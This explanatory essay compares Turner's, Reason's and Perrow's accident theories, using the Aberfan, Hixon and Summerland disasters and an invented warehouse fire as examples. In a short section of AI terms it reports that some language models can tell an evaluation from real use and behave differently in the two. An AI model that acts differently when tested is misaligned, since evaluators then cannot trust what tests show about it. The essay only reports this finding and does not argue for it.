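# Latent conditions and disaster incubation: how accident theories explain what sets off a dormant flaw

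## Dormant flaws, triggers and the three theories

Accident theories explain in general terms why serious accidents happen in places such as power stations, ships, mines and hospitals. Three of them deal with a pattern that recurs in official inquiries, in which a weakness sits in a system for months or years without hurting anyone until some event causes it to do harm. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied the period before the accident and called it an incubation period. James Reason, a British psychologist, studied the weakness and came to call it a latent condition. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought that in some technologies the problem lay in the design of the whole system rather than in either of these.

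An invented case illustrates the disagreement. A contractor servicing the sprinklers in a warehouse closes the main water valve and leaves without reopening it. For eight months nothing happens, and the sprinkler heads look the same as always to the staff who walk under them every day. Then one night a battery charger overheats and sets fire to the cardboard next to it. The nearest sprinkler head opens as it should, but no water comes out, and the building burns down by morning.

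What caused the loss, the valve or the fire?

Real sprinklers fail in much the same way, though they are reliable on the whole. Between 2015 and 2019, they operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off, according to NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association. An earlier fact sheet, NFPA (2017), reported that in 59% of failures somebody had shut the system off, which presumably includes deliberate shut-offs as well as forgotten valves.

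Both the valve and the fire caused the loss, in one sense of "cause". Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, distinguishes a sufficient cause, which brings about the outcome by itself provided nothing else changes, from a necessary or but-for cause, without which the outcome would not have happened. The valve and the fire were both necessary causes, and neither was sufficient. Many other things were necessary too. The building would still be standing if nobody had stacked cardboard beside the charger, or if the company had gone bankrupt in the spring. Hopkins points out that the list of but-for causes has no end, and he would keep only those that someone is in a position to control. The valve and the fire both stay on that shorter list, because somebody could have checked the valve and serviced the charger that started the fire.

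They are different sorts of thing, though. The shut valve is a state and the fire is an event. A state alone does not produce an accident, as *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on Perrow's ideas, points out: events cause other events, given a certain state. So "why did the warehouse burn down?" hides two questions. Ask why there was a fire on that night and not some other, and the answer is the charger. Ask why a fire that one sprinkler head would probably have controlled took the whole building, and the answer is the valve. (By NFPA Journal's count, only one head opened in 77% of the fires where sprinklers operated.)

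What people do next depends on which question they ask. An owner who blames the fire will replace the chargers, which prevents that fire but not the next one, in the wiring. One who blames the valve will have someone check the valves every week, which helps against any fire. That person would also have had eight months to find the shut valve, while the charger may have overheated for only an hour. But a shut valve does no harm in a building that never catches fire, and a warehouse full of bad chargers will keep having fires that do some damage even when the sprinklers work. Turner and Reason would have started by asking how a contractor could leave the site without anyone checking his work, which neither owner has yet asked.

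### Hazards and defences

A hazard is anything that can do harm. In the warehouse, the hazard is the large quantity of cardboard and whatever might set it alight. A defence is anything meant to stop a hazard from doing harm, whether a machine, a rule such as a smoking ban, or a person such as a night watchman.

Defence in depth means placing different defences one behind another, so that a fire that gets past the smoke alarm still has to get past the sprinklers and then the fire doors. Redundancy means having more than one of the same component, such as two pumps on the sprinkler main, so that if one breaks down, the other can still do the job. The two shouldn't be confused. In the warehouse, a second pump would be useless behind a shut valve, but a fire door would still help.

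Defence in depth is appealing partly because independent defences rarely all fail at once. Suppose that the alarm, the sprinklers and the fire doors each fail independently in one fire out of ten. All three then fail together in one fire out of a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the sprinkler valve is shut, the sprinklers fail every time, and all three defences fail together in one fire out of a hundred. The chance of losing the building to any given fire has gone up tenfold, but the people who work there cannot tell from the sprinklers, which do nothing until there is a fire. Hopkins argues that major accidents generally come from defences that everyone wrongly believed were in place, rather than from a wildly improbable run of simultaneous failures.

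A dormant flaw is a weakness that is present in a system but not yet doing visible harm. The trigger is the event or change after which the flaw does harm. We use these terms because neither belongs to any one of the three theories.

Defences also have a drawback. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, thought that engineers had made many high-risk technologies largely proof against single failures, which he called an enormous achievement. But the layers of safeguards also make a system opaque to its operators, who spend much of their time watching dials. He believed the greatest danger now came from delayed-action mistakes, mostly by managers and organisations, that accumulated behind the safeguards.

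### Before Turner

Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023) write in *Barry Turner*, a study of Turner's and Perrow's work, that before Turner people largely treated disasters as unique or random, and so concentrated on responding to them rather than preventing them. That is fair for disasters but would be too sweeping for ordinary workplace injuries, where prevention already had a literature and a rough theory.

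Much of that theory came from engineering. *It's time to step it up* describes early models as linear and based on "energy" and "barriers". In these models, an accident happens when something hot, heavy or fast reaches a person, and the remedy is to put a barrier in the way. If an accident still happens, the natural response is to add another barrier or alarm.

H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, set out the best-known model in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He pictured an injury as the last of five falling dominoes. The first stands for ancestry and social environment, the second for a fault in the person, such as recklessness, the third for an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, the fourth for the accident and the fifth for the injury. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that for every domino but the first, the model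 mainly treats the person as the cause. Heinrich advised removing the third domino, the one just before the accident, and leaving ancestry alone.

The domino picture does not fit even Heinrich's own theory. In a row of dominoes, the first fall is enough to bring down the last, but Heinrich conceded, in a passage Hopkins quotes, that the chain often breaks, since a person with faults may not act unsafely and an unsafe act may not lead to an accident.

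The domino model fits the warehouse case even less well. The contractor's lapse can count as an unsafe act, but the next domino stands for eight months before a battery charger from outside the row knocks it over. A model of dormant flaws has to explain both the delay and the outside trigger. It also has to show whether safety engineers should focus on the step just before the accident, as Heinrich wanted.

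### Turner, Perrow and Reason

Turner's theory came first. He published an analysis of public inquiries into three disasters in 1976 and *Man-made Disasters* in 1978. Bills and colleagues report that for the book he looked for common patterns in 84 official British accident reports. Under his theory, the loss of the warehouse began during the eight months, when people missed or misread events that contradicted what everyone believed about the building's safety, and the fire only revealed them. He wrote that once enough such events have built up, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant".

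In August 1979 a former student invited Perrow to advise the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Perrow already had what he later called a primitive theory about complexity and coupling. He applied it to the hearing transcripts and in thirty days wrote a 45-page paper, which also covered tankers, aircraft and chemical plants. Unlike Turner, who built his theory from the reports, Perrow had most of his before he read the transcripts, which is a reason to ask how well it explains accidents he did not choose. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which sets out the full theory, he argues that when the parts of a system can affect one another in unexpected ways, with no slack between them, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. On this view the system's structure causes the accident,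 and adding safeguards may make things worse by adding complexity.

Perrow's book opens with a morning of mishaps, retold in Psych Safety's summary, *Normal Accidents*. Somebody due at a job interview breaks the coffee pot, then locks the keys in the car. The neighbour's car has a failed generator and the bus drivers are on strike, so the person misses the interview. Each mishap is trivial and each had a backup. Perrow concludes that none of them caused the missed interview.

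The warehouse is a poor example for Perrow's theory, because a shut valve followed by a fire leads predictably to a burnt building. He would presumably have classed it as a component failure accident, in which failures follow one another in an expected sequence. He accepted that most accidents are of this kind. His theory is about the others, and about technologies such as nuclear power in which they could be catastrophic.

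Reason set out his version in 1990, in the paper already mentioned and in the book *Human Error*, and revised it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He held that earlier decisions, often by people far from the scene, leave weaknesses that do no harm until they combine with a local trigger to get through the defences. An accident needs both, but he thought safety staff should focus on the weaknesses, because they can look for those in advance and are unlikely to foresee every trigger.

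Reason first called these weaknesses latent failures. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace his later term, latent conditions, to advice from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Wreathall objected that a decision can create a weakness without being an error. For example, a manager who cuts the maintenance budget in a bad year may be choosing sensibly among poor options, even if a valve goes unchecked as a result. Wreathall also gave Reason the idea of defence in depth, which was standard in the nuclear industry and later led to the picture of Swiss cheese slices.

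### Who had read whom

How much the three men took from one another is less clear than the dates suggest. Bills and colleagues report a previously unpublished letter in which Perrow confirmed that he had read Turner's *Man-made Disasters* while writing *Normal Accidents*. Some readers have wrongly concluded that he did not know Turner's work, because *Normal Accidents* does not cite Turner in either the 1984 edition or the expanded 1999 edition.

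Perrow seems to have made little use of Turner's work. In a November 1995 letter to Turner's widow, printed by Bills and colleagues, he called it the earliest attempt to think about disasters in organisational terms, and useful for that, but said that he and Turner had little in common. Turner was strongest on culture, while Perrow was interested in structure, in a small set of very risky systems, and had little concern with recovery "or even prevention".

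In 1994, Perrow cited Turner for the observation that an inquiry turns a messy problem into a tidy one. In the same passage, he warned that investigators examine only the systems that failed, never those with the same features that did not. This warning applies to all three theories, since Turner, Perrow and Reason all drew heavily on accident reports. Such reports can show that burnt warehouses had shut valves, but not how many warehouses with shut valves have not burned.

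Reason's 1990 paper cites Perrow's *Normal Accidents* for the claim that complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems will contain more latent failures, but it does not cite Turner. Larouzee and Le Coze say only that Reason may have turned Turner's incubation period into his metaphor of "resident pathogens", flaws that lie in an organisation as germs lie in a body. In 1994 Turner described the preconditions of disaster and, citing Reason, noted that one researcher had since called them pathogens. In 2016 Reason discussed Turner first in a survey of other theories, credited him with laying the groundwork, and said that incubation did not necessarily conflict with latent conditions.

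### Terms from artificial intelligence

Several writers have since applied these theories to artificial intelligence. A language model is a program that takes in text, works out how likely each possible next word or fragment is, and writes by picking one after another. Its output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these by training, which means running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Because developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line and can't inspect it as they could a valve, they learn about it largely through evaluations, which are tests that put a model through set tasks or situations and record what it does. But some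 models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

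## Turner: how a disaster incubates and what ends the incubation

Turner defined a disaster by the failure of precautions that people had trusted, not by its death toll. UNESP's *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides on the 1997 edition of *Man-made Disasters*, sets out his definition. A disaster is an event, concentrated in time and space, that threatens a society or a fairly self-sufficient part of one with major unintended consequences, because precautions that the culture had accepted as adequate have collapsed. By this definition, a fishing port that expects to lose a boat most winters, and does, is not having disasters, even though people drown.

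An explanation of a disaster therefore has to start with what people believed, possibly years before it happened. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Turner compared the public inquiries into three British disasters.

### Aberfan, Hixon and Summerland

At 9.15 am on Friday 21 October 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountainside onto the Welsh village of Aberfan. The heap, Tip No. 7, stood 500 feet above the village, on top of springs that had turned the waste to liquid. About 100,000 tons of it flowed downhill, hit a farm and buried Pantglas Junior School, killing 109 children and five teachers there. In all, 144 people died, as McLean (2009) recounts in *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*.

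The Ordnance Survey map showed the springs, and the tips had moved before. In *1967 Speech on Aberfan Inquiry*, Gibson-Watt (1967) told the House of Commons that Tip 4 slid in 1944, Tip 5 slipped between 1947 and 1951, and Tip 7 itself slid in 1963 and moved further between 1964 and the disaster. The waste in the 1944 slide travelled about 500 metres, according to a page on the American Geophysical Union's blog site (AGU, 2016).

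On 6 January 1968, an express train hit a road transporter that was slowly carrying a 120-ton transformer over a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, killing eleven people. The crossing had automatic half-barriers, which came down when a train approached and gave road users about 24 seconds to get clear. Nothing warned the train driver if the road was blocked. Palmer and Stuart (1968), a philosopher and an express driver, pointed out that the train was doing 75 mph and needed about a mile to stop, but its driver could see only the last 300 yards before the crossing.

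The Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968) states that the transporter's leading driver, B. H. Groves, had slowed to about two miles an hour so that a colleague could judge by eye whether the load would fit under the overhead wires. At that speed a vehicle covers about 70 feet in 24 seconds, which was not enough to clear the crossing. Groves should have telephoned the signalman before crossing, but he had not seen the notice with that instruction.

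The fire that began on the evening of 2 August 1973 at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, killed fifty people. Three boys were smoking in a disused kiosk beside the building, and a discarded cigarette set the kiosk alight. The kiosk collapsed against the building, according to ITV's *Firefighter recalls 'heaps of bodies by the doors' during Summerland Disaster* (2023). ITV's *Summerland 50th anniversary* (2023) reports that the outer wall was partly made of Galbestos, which was not fire-resistant, and that a 12-inch gap separated it from an inner wall of combustible fibreboard. The fire climbed the gap to a roof of Oroglas, a transparent plastic, which burned out in about ten minutes.

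For his book, Turner used 84 reports covering eleven years (Choo, 2008, *Organizational disasters*). His method was grounded theory, in which the researcher starts without a hypothesis, builds categories from the material, and revises them by comparing cases. This suits long reports full of unexpected detail. But the categories are bound to fit the cases they came from, so a better test is how well they work on other accidents, including those in which governments took no interest.

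### The six stages

Turner split the life of a disaster into six stages, and the Hixon disaster fits them well. The first stage is a notionally normal starting point, at which people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. Parliament had required staff and gates at public level crossings since 1845, and at busy ones a signalman could not clear the signals for a train until he had shut the gates to the road. People came to believe that every crossing worked this way. The starting point was only notionally normal because in 1966, by the Ministry of Transport's figures, 514 of Britain's 2,500 public crossings had gates that did not interlock with the signals.

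During the incubation period that follows, events that conflict with the accepted beliefs accumulate, and people fail to notice them or misread them. Turner called these conflicting events "discrepant events". Before Hixon, they included a near miss at another crossing and a decision about paperwork in a ministry.

A precipitating event ends the incubation period. At Hixon, this was the arrival of a train while the transporter was on the line. Turner's fourth stage, onset, is the immediate damage, which may be quick or slow and may cover a small or large area. In the fifth, rescue and salvage, people make hasty first corrections to their beliefs. In the sixth, full cultural readjustment, they hold an inquiry and revise their beliefs and precautions. The barrister in charge of the Hixon inquiry heard evidence for 41 days, visited crossings in France and Holland, and decided that half-barriers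 could be made acceptably safe. Presumably the revised beliefs then become the normal starting point for any later incubation.

### How discrepant events go unnoticed

Turner found four broad reasons why nobody connects the discrepant events. One is that the events don't fit what people already believe. Groves was an experienced man, and he recognised from the road sign that the crossing was automatic. He told the inquiry he had assumed that something in the mechanism would stop the train while his load was on the line, which was roughly true of the old crossings but not of this one.

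Turner put decoys, real problems that draw attention away from bigger ones, under the same heading. At Aberfan the decoy was tailings, the fine wet waste from washing coal. Merthyr Council had complained about the danger from slurry behind the Pantglas schools, and the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines, accepted in a letter that tailings on the mountainside were a likely danger to the school. Its staff also blamed slurry for the 1963 slide. CHISE's *Aberfan disaster* records that they had stopped tipping tailings there by May 1965, and that an engineer reported that "otherwise the tip remains stable". The Board could feel it had dealt with the complaint, although the rest of the tip still lay on the springs.

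Outsiders' complaints also get nowhere, as one did before the Hixon accident. On 8 November 1966 a lorry carrying a crane grounded on an automatic crossing at Leominster, and the driver got it clear as an express went past. His employer, Robert Wynn and Sons, which would also own the Hixon transporter, wrote to British Railways to complain about the short warning time. According to Commercial Motor's *Hixon crash report* (1968), a senior railway manager replied that the hazard had been "of your firm's making", and did not mention the telephone. The inquiry thought that the Hixon accident would in all probability not have happened if he had. Wynn's directors, annoyed at his tone, let the matter drop.

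Difficulty in handling information is another reason. Choo lists several forms from Turner. The important fact may be buried among irrelevant ones, turn up only in the crisis, or reach someone who treats it passively or cannot connect it with anything else. The Ministry of Transport had sent the telephone rule to the police and others in a set of technical requirements, but left it out of the explanatory note for laymen. The Aberfan tribunal found that one divisional engineer had received a memorandum so sensible that following it would probably have prevented the disaster. It went into a drawer, and he forgot about it until 1965.

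Turner included "strangers" here too, meaning visitors and trespassers, because an organisation cannot brief people it does not know are coming. The boys at Summerland were strangers. Groves and his crew were nearly strangers, although the Ministry had authorised their route and a police car escorted them.

Rules can also fall so far behind practice that breaking them looks normal. Haulage crews knew that electric wires usually hung more than two feet above the height on the warning sign, so they often ignored the sign and looked at the wires. The law also required the transporter to carry an attendant who would warn the driver of danger. The attendant at Hixon said he would point out a notice if he saw one, but did not think it was part of his duty. (Diane Vaughan's "normalisation of deviance", a later idea, is a close relative.)

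Finally, people are reluctant to fear the worst. British Railways had considered that a vehicle might stall on an automatic crossing, but judged this too unlikely to worry about. The late evacuation at Summerland is probably another example, though the fire alarm also failed to sound. UNESP adds that people may play down the danger even after the accident. At the Aberfan inquiry, the Coal Board denied for days that the 1963 slide had happened, though its traces were plainly visible on the hillside.

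Shaba (2015), in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?*, finds much the same themes in offshore accidents, including the Macondo blowout. This gives some support from cases Turner never saw, but less than it seems to, because the themes are so broad that an investigator would struggle to find a large accident without at least one.

Turner did not count a failure as part of the incubation if people recognised a warning for what it was and merely responded badly. An incident with no other cause is more likely to be an ordinary accident than a disaster in his sense. The line is hard to draw in practice. Railway officials had known since early 1964 that large vehicles were a hazard on these crossings, and the Hixon inquiry traced the accident to a failure to deal with "a hazard of which they were aware". This suggests a recognised warning, but the inquiry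 also found, with some astonishment, that none of them had grasped that there might be a serious accident every time such a vehicle crossed. Turner could reasonably count that as misreading the warning, though someone less sympathetic could say that almost any bad response is a misreading by this reasoning.

### The precipitating event

UNESP lists the features Turner gave the precipitating event. Only a few dissidents can predict it. Its physical force makes everyone accept that they have to think again. It connects with many of the chains of discrepant events at once. It may be instantaneous, with the harm soon after, or progressive, with one surprise after another.

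The exception for dissidents matters because some people may know about a hazard that surprises those in charge. When the Coal Board's chairman, Lord Robens, reached Aberfan 36 hours after the slide, he blamed an unknown spring under the tip. McLean reports that the villagers contradicted him at once, having known about the spring all their lives.

Turner also thought that the precipitating event reveals the "latent structure" of what had built up. In later work, which Bills and colleagues quote, he wrote that an unintended event traces out whatever parts of the system it does not destroy. The Summerland fire literally traced a route that the designers had unintentionally built for it, through the wall, up the gap and across the roof. Another fire against the same wall would probably have taken the same route.

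Turner could call the last error relatively unimportant because stopping three boys from smoking in a kiosk would not have changed the wall or the roof, and something else would eventually have started a fire.

The evidence from Hixon fits Turner's account less well. On 7 December 1967, thirty days before the accident, another Wynn driver, T. W. Cromwell, took a transformer from the same depot over the same crossing. He had already telephoned his head office about the height of the wires, and at the crossing he asked the police escort to ring the signalman. The telephone rule was already buried and the cautions were already missing that day, but there was no accident. The two journeys differed largely in what the man in the front cab did.

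People's actions in the final moments can also change how many die. When Groves saw the train he accelerated, and so did A. L. Illsley in the rear tractor, deliberately driving into its path. The train therefore hit only the last seven or eight feet of the transformer, and the inquiry thought a squarer impact might have killed many more. At Aberfan, timing greatly affected the death toll. The tip slid on the last morning before the half-term holiday, and three days later the school would have been empty. Turner's remark is therefore more accurate about why a disaster happened than about how bad it was.

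### Why large disasters need an organisation

Turner had another reason for playing down the last error. He argued that one person making one mistake can seldom cause a disaster in a place that people think is safe. The person also needs a large organisation's resources and unwitting help, and a good deal of time.

Turner argued that an organisation is a hierarchy set up to carry out tasks, and is good at turning a small instruction near the centre into a lot of orderly work further out. It does this just as well when the instruction is mistaken. The hierarchy amplifies an unintended change near the centre into a large, well-organised error rather than many small random ones. Turner called this an "anti-task". He thought that a disaster needs much the same things as a successful project, and that a string of random events is most unlikely to produce one.

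The decision about paperwork before Hixon shows how this works. For each abnormal load, the Ministry of Transport issued a special order that set out the route and any cautions it thought necessary. In July 1966 the Ministry decided not to include cautions about automatic crossings. Without anyone making the mistake again, every later order for a route over an automatic crossing left out the one warning that would have mattered. The order for the Hixon journey had three cautions, two about crossing bridges at a crawl and one about the headroom under a railway bridge. Groves paid attention to the cautions he got, but none of them covered the automatic crossing. The Ministry, the haulage firm and the police then cooperated to bring a 120-ton transformer to the crossing.

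Aberfan is simpler. It takes years of steady work to put that much waste on a mountainside.

The argument is persuasive about where the scale of a disaster comes from, but less persuasive in ruling out coincidence. The Ministry's omission explains why an uninformed driver would sooner or later be on an automatic crossing, but the collision also required the express to arrive in the same minute.

According to Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker finds Turner and Reason too "Newtonian", meaning too mechanical and too interested in the broken component that triggered the accident. This is an odd criticism of Turner, who thought the last error hardly mattered and blamed the ordinary working of the hierarchy. Perrow's complaint was nearly the opposite. Reviewing a book that drew heavily on Turner, he liked a diagram of the failures behind the 1965 Cambrian Colliery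 accident because it showed some important ones that the investigating committee had ignored. But he wrote that, used as a general blueprint, the diagram made everything equally important. Perrow's criticism seems better, because Turner explains how to find the chains of events leading to a disaster but gives little help in ranking them.

### Does the theory explain timing?

If almost any event could have ended the incubation, it is hard to see how the theory could explain why the disaster came in one year and not another. The precipitating event may also be recognisable only by its result. Fourteen months before the Hixon disaster, a sudden and frightening near miss at Leominster exposed the same gap. It would have been the precipitating event of a Leominster disaster if the driver had been slower with his clutch, but he got clear, so it became one more discrepant event in the incubation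 of Hixon.

The best reply is that incubation makes a disaster more likely without determining when it will happen. Suppose a site has 50 small mishaps a year, and at first only one in a thousand would get past the precautions. The expected wait for a disaster is then 20 years. If the precautions decay until one mishap in ten would get past them, the expected wait falls to about ten weeks. In this invented example, the theory could explain why a disaster has become likely even though it cannot identify which mishap will cause it. Turner's own question, which Ansell quotes, was what stops people from getting and using advance warning, and for that purpose the likelihood of a disaster matters more than its date.

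How well the reply works depends on the case. It works best for Aberfan, where the danger grew physically as the waste piled up and the tip finally moved without a cigarette or a train to set it off. Hixon fits fairly well, since the risk rose whenever the railway installed another automatic crossing on a road that heavy loads used. Summerland fits less well, because its walls and roof were presumably about as flammable on the day it opened as on the night it burned. The mistakes had piled up during design and construction, and after that a disaster needed only a fire to start. Calling the whole period "incubation" suggests that the danger grew throughout, which it may not have.

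Turner's material cannot settle the matter, because testing the reply would require counts of mishaps over time, including at places that had no disasters. Perrow warned that inquiries leave those places out.

### Power, hindsight and Pidgeon's revision

Merthyr Council's complaint about the slurry was specific and in writing. Calling what followed a failure to handle information is slightly too lenient on the Coal Board. McLean describes the Board as a "state within a state" and the council, then the smallest unitary authority in Wales, as powerless against it.

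Turner wrote that powerful groups can specify which hazards they will recognise and impose the precautions they think necessary, and that people who see the danger differently may face an official definition of it. But he did not list power separately among his four reasons. Tombs (1990), who attributes to Turner the formula that energy plus misinformation makes a disaster, extended the idea of the dismissed outsider. He argued that managers treat their own workers as outsiders too, so that people without executive authority have no legitimate voice in safety.

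Turner asked readers not to judge decision-makers too harshly by what everyone learned later, and to look instead at how a way of thinking becomes part of an organisation's procedures until following it seems rational. Counsel for the Ministry said something similar at the Hixon inquiry, and the barrister in charge promised to bear it in mind. The warning also applies to Turner's theory, because an event counts as discrepant only when somebody can say what it was discrepant with, which is far easier after the disaster. Turner also depended on what the people running each inquiry were willing to say. The Summerland commission concluded that there were "no villains", according to the website Summerland Fire Disaster, while the Aberfan tribunal put the blame squarely on the Coal Board, according to Glamorgan Archives' *The Aberfan Tribunal*. Someone comparing the two reports might mistake a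 difference between the inquiries for a difference between the disasters.

Turner died in 1995. Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist who had worked with him, completed the second edition of *Man-made Disasters* in 1997 and wrote a new chapter, starting from Turner's notes. The chapter covers safety culture, the design of institutions, and "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. The original theory described how disasters came about, and Pidgeon wanted to know what a safe organisation would look like.

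He soon became more cautious about how much organisations learn. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, argue that organisations can be very resistant to learning the full lessons of past accidents, and name two common obstacles. One is difficulty with information, which Turner's original account also described. The other is blame and organisational politics, and by including it they give power a more definite place in the theory than Turner did. They offer aviation's systems for learning from incidents as an example of how an industry can redesign itself to get round both obstacles. Turner thought that organisations could keep improving, but that even their successful strategies would depend partly on luck.

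## Reason: latent conditions, active failures and local triggers

Reason's work on disasters grew out of his study of small everyday mistakes. Larouzee and Le Coze recount that in the early 1970s he was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. They report that he then started keeping a record of his own slips and soon had his wife and students doing the same. The teapot mistake interested him because it was far from random, since he was doing two similar jobs at once and part of one had ended up in the other.

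In the 1980s Reason turned to studying accidents in which many people died. When he died in February 2025, Australia's Defence Flight Safety Bureau (2025) paid tribute to him as the creator of the Swiss cheese model, for which he is still best known. The theory behind the model is older and more extensive.

### Active and latent failures

In his 1990 paper, Reason defined active failures as "those errors and violations having an immediate adverse effect". An error is unintended, like the cat food mistake, while a violation deliberately breaks a rule. He associated active failures with the people who operate a system directly, such as pilots, signalmen, ships' crews and control room staff.

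Reason defined latent failures as "decisions or actions, the damaging consequences of which may lie dormant" for long periods, until they combine with "local triggering factors" to get through the system's defences. Their defining feature is that they were in the system well before anyone could have recognised the start of an accident. He expected them to come mostly from people far from the controls, including designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

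The local trigger can be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. In the warehouse, it was a fault in a battery charger, and nobody on site that night did anything wrong.

The distinction between latent and active failures depends on when the harm comes, although Reason's lists of job titles make it easy to read as one between workers and bosses. Maintenance staff look out of place in a list of remote decision-makers because they work directly on the equipment, as did the contractor who left the sprinkler valve shut. His lapse still counts as a latent failure because it did no harm for eight months. If he had shut the same valve during a fire, it would have been an active failure.

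Reason's later switch to "latent condition", a term Wreathall had suggested, changed the theory as well as the wording. In 1990 he assumed that latent failures began mainly with the errors of senior decision-makers. By the time he wrote *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, he held that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be", and that any strategic decision could introduce a weakness. For example, a hospital may well be right to buy all its drug pumps from one maker, because spares are cheaper and staff know the equipment, but any design fault will then affect every ward at once.

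The new term also fits because a dormant flaw is a state, such as a shut valve or a ward full of identical pumps. But "condition" can cover nearly anything about an organisation, which caused trouble later.

### Resident pathogens

Reason took his main metaphor from medicine, which he had studied for two years. He compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that live harmlessly in a healthy body until stress or a poison helps them cause disease. On this view, an accident in a well-defended system, like cancer or heart disease, has no single cause. It requires several factors to combine, each necessary but not sufficient on its own.

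Reason drew five assumptions from the metaphor:

1. The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely it is that some of them will meet the triggers needed to complete an accident.
2. Complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems contain more pathogens. Simpler systems probably need fewer pathogens for an accident, because they have fewer defences.
3. The higher a person's position in an organisation, the more opportunity that person has to create pathogens.
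4. It is virtually impossible to foresee all the local triggers, though people could and should anticipate some. People with enough access and knowledge can assess the pathogens.
5. Safety specialists would therefore achieve more by finding and neutralising pathogens than by trying to prevent active failures, as they mostly had until then.

The practical advice in the fifth assumption depends on the fourth, which is weaker than it looks because it compares finding *all* the triggers with finding *some* of the pathogens. Inspectors won't find every pathogen either, and some triggers are easy to foresee, such as a fire in a warehouse full of cardboard.

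A better reason to target latent conditions is that they persist, so an inspector who misses the shut valve in March can still find it in April. Removing a latent condition may also prevent many different errors. Reason explained this with a distinction between types and tokens, which Patrick Hudson of the University of Leiden had first applied to accidents. Poor training is a type, and each resulting mistake is a token of it. Better training prevents a class of mistakes, including some that nobody has thought of, whereas a new rule against last week's mistake prevents only that one. Reason called making such rules "tokenism". When explaining this to doctors, he compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time for ever, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

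The first assumption is the weakest of the five because it implies that all pathogens are equally dangerous. A warehouse whose only pathogen is a shut main valve is probably more dangerous than a warehouse with ten pathogens that are all faded safety notices.

Reason wrote that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were still too vague. He also saw an awkward resemblance to the old idea that some people are accident-prone. Researchers had abandoned that idea when they found that the people who had the most accidents kept changing, and that they could not identify an accident-prone personality. Reason thought his own idea would fail similarly if people could recognise latent failures only after an accident.

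### From five planes to Swiss cheese

Reason and Wreathall first drew the model in a pub one evening in 1987. Reason was struggling with his book *Human Error* and thought he should first say what ought to go right in an organisation in order to understand what went wrong. Wreathall, who was staying with him, drew a set of overlapping planes on a paper napkin, and Reason added the holes.

The planes stand for five things that any productive organisation needs: decision-makers, line management, preconditions such as sound equipment and a skilled workforce, the productive work itself, and defences. Weakness passes from one plane to the next and changes form on the way. Suppose the directors of a factory decide to save money, and the head of maintenance loses two fitters. The remaining fitters are tired and behind with their work. One of them skips a test of the backup pump, which then does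 not start when the main pump fails. The links between planes are loose, because tired fitters can make many different mistakes and may be tired for reasons unrelated to the budget.

Reason also explained why sensible directors make such decisions. Spending on production brings fairly certain results, and good news about output is quick and clear. Spending on safety mostly results in an absence of accidents, which is hard to see and partly due to luck. A company that has just weakened its defences may get the same reports as before.

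In Reason's 1990 drawing, a bad decision by senior managers led to an accident through someone's unsafe act. After studying accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, he added a second route in 1993, from management decisions straight to the defences. He kept both routes in his 1997 book, which has a fuller and a simpler version of the model. In the fuller version, a hazard causes losses by passing through holes in a row of defences. A triangle beneath the defences shows where the holes come from. Organisational and workplace factors lead to unsafe acts, and latent conditions also weaken the defences directly through a separate path. Hopkins finds the simpler version less helpful because it shows the holes but not what produced them.

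The simpler drawing became famous anyway. Rob Lee, who ran the Australian bureau that investigated air accidents, had suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, prompted by the round holes in one of the 1990 drawings. Reason used it in a 2000 article for doctors because they knew less about the subject than people in aviation or nuclear power. Each slice is a defence, each hole is a weakness, and an arrow passes through all the holes to reach the losses. The picture does not show the difference between active failures and latent conditions, though the article explains it.

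Many people who use "Reason's model" rely on the Swiss cheese picture, which contains less of his theory than any other version, and they misunderstand parts of the model as a result. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 study in which Thomas Perneger showed the picture without any text to health professionals who regularly used the model. They generally understood that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure, but only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and about half thought the arrow led to an error rather than to harm.

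### How holes line up

Reason pointed out that the holes in a working system, unlike the holes in real cheese, are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one layer does not normally matter, because the next layer stops the hazard. An accident usually happens only when holes in many layers line up for a moment.

Reason wrote that active failures usually affect the defences only briefly, while latent conditions can leave holes in them that last for years. For example, a hospital monitor's alarm may be broken for months, while a nurse leaves the bedside for only five minutes. The broken alarm puts patients at risk throughout those months, but a patient whose breathing fails will come to harm only while the nurse is away. As with the warehouse fire, the trigger explains the timing, which Turner's theory did not explain well.

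Besides making holes in the defences, latent conditions can help to produce the trigger, because fatigue, time pressure, poor equipment and too few staff make people more likely to make errors. If the ward is short of money, the hospital may put off repairing the alarm and also leave one nurse to do the work of two. The holes then line up more often than they would by chance, which the US health agency AHRQ describes as distressingly common in health care.

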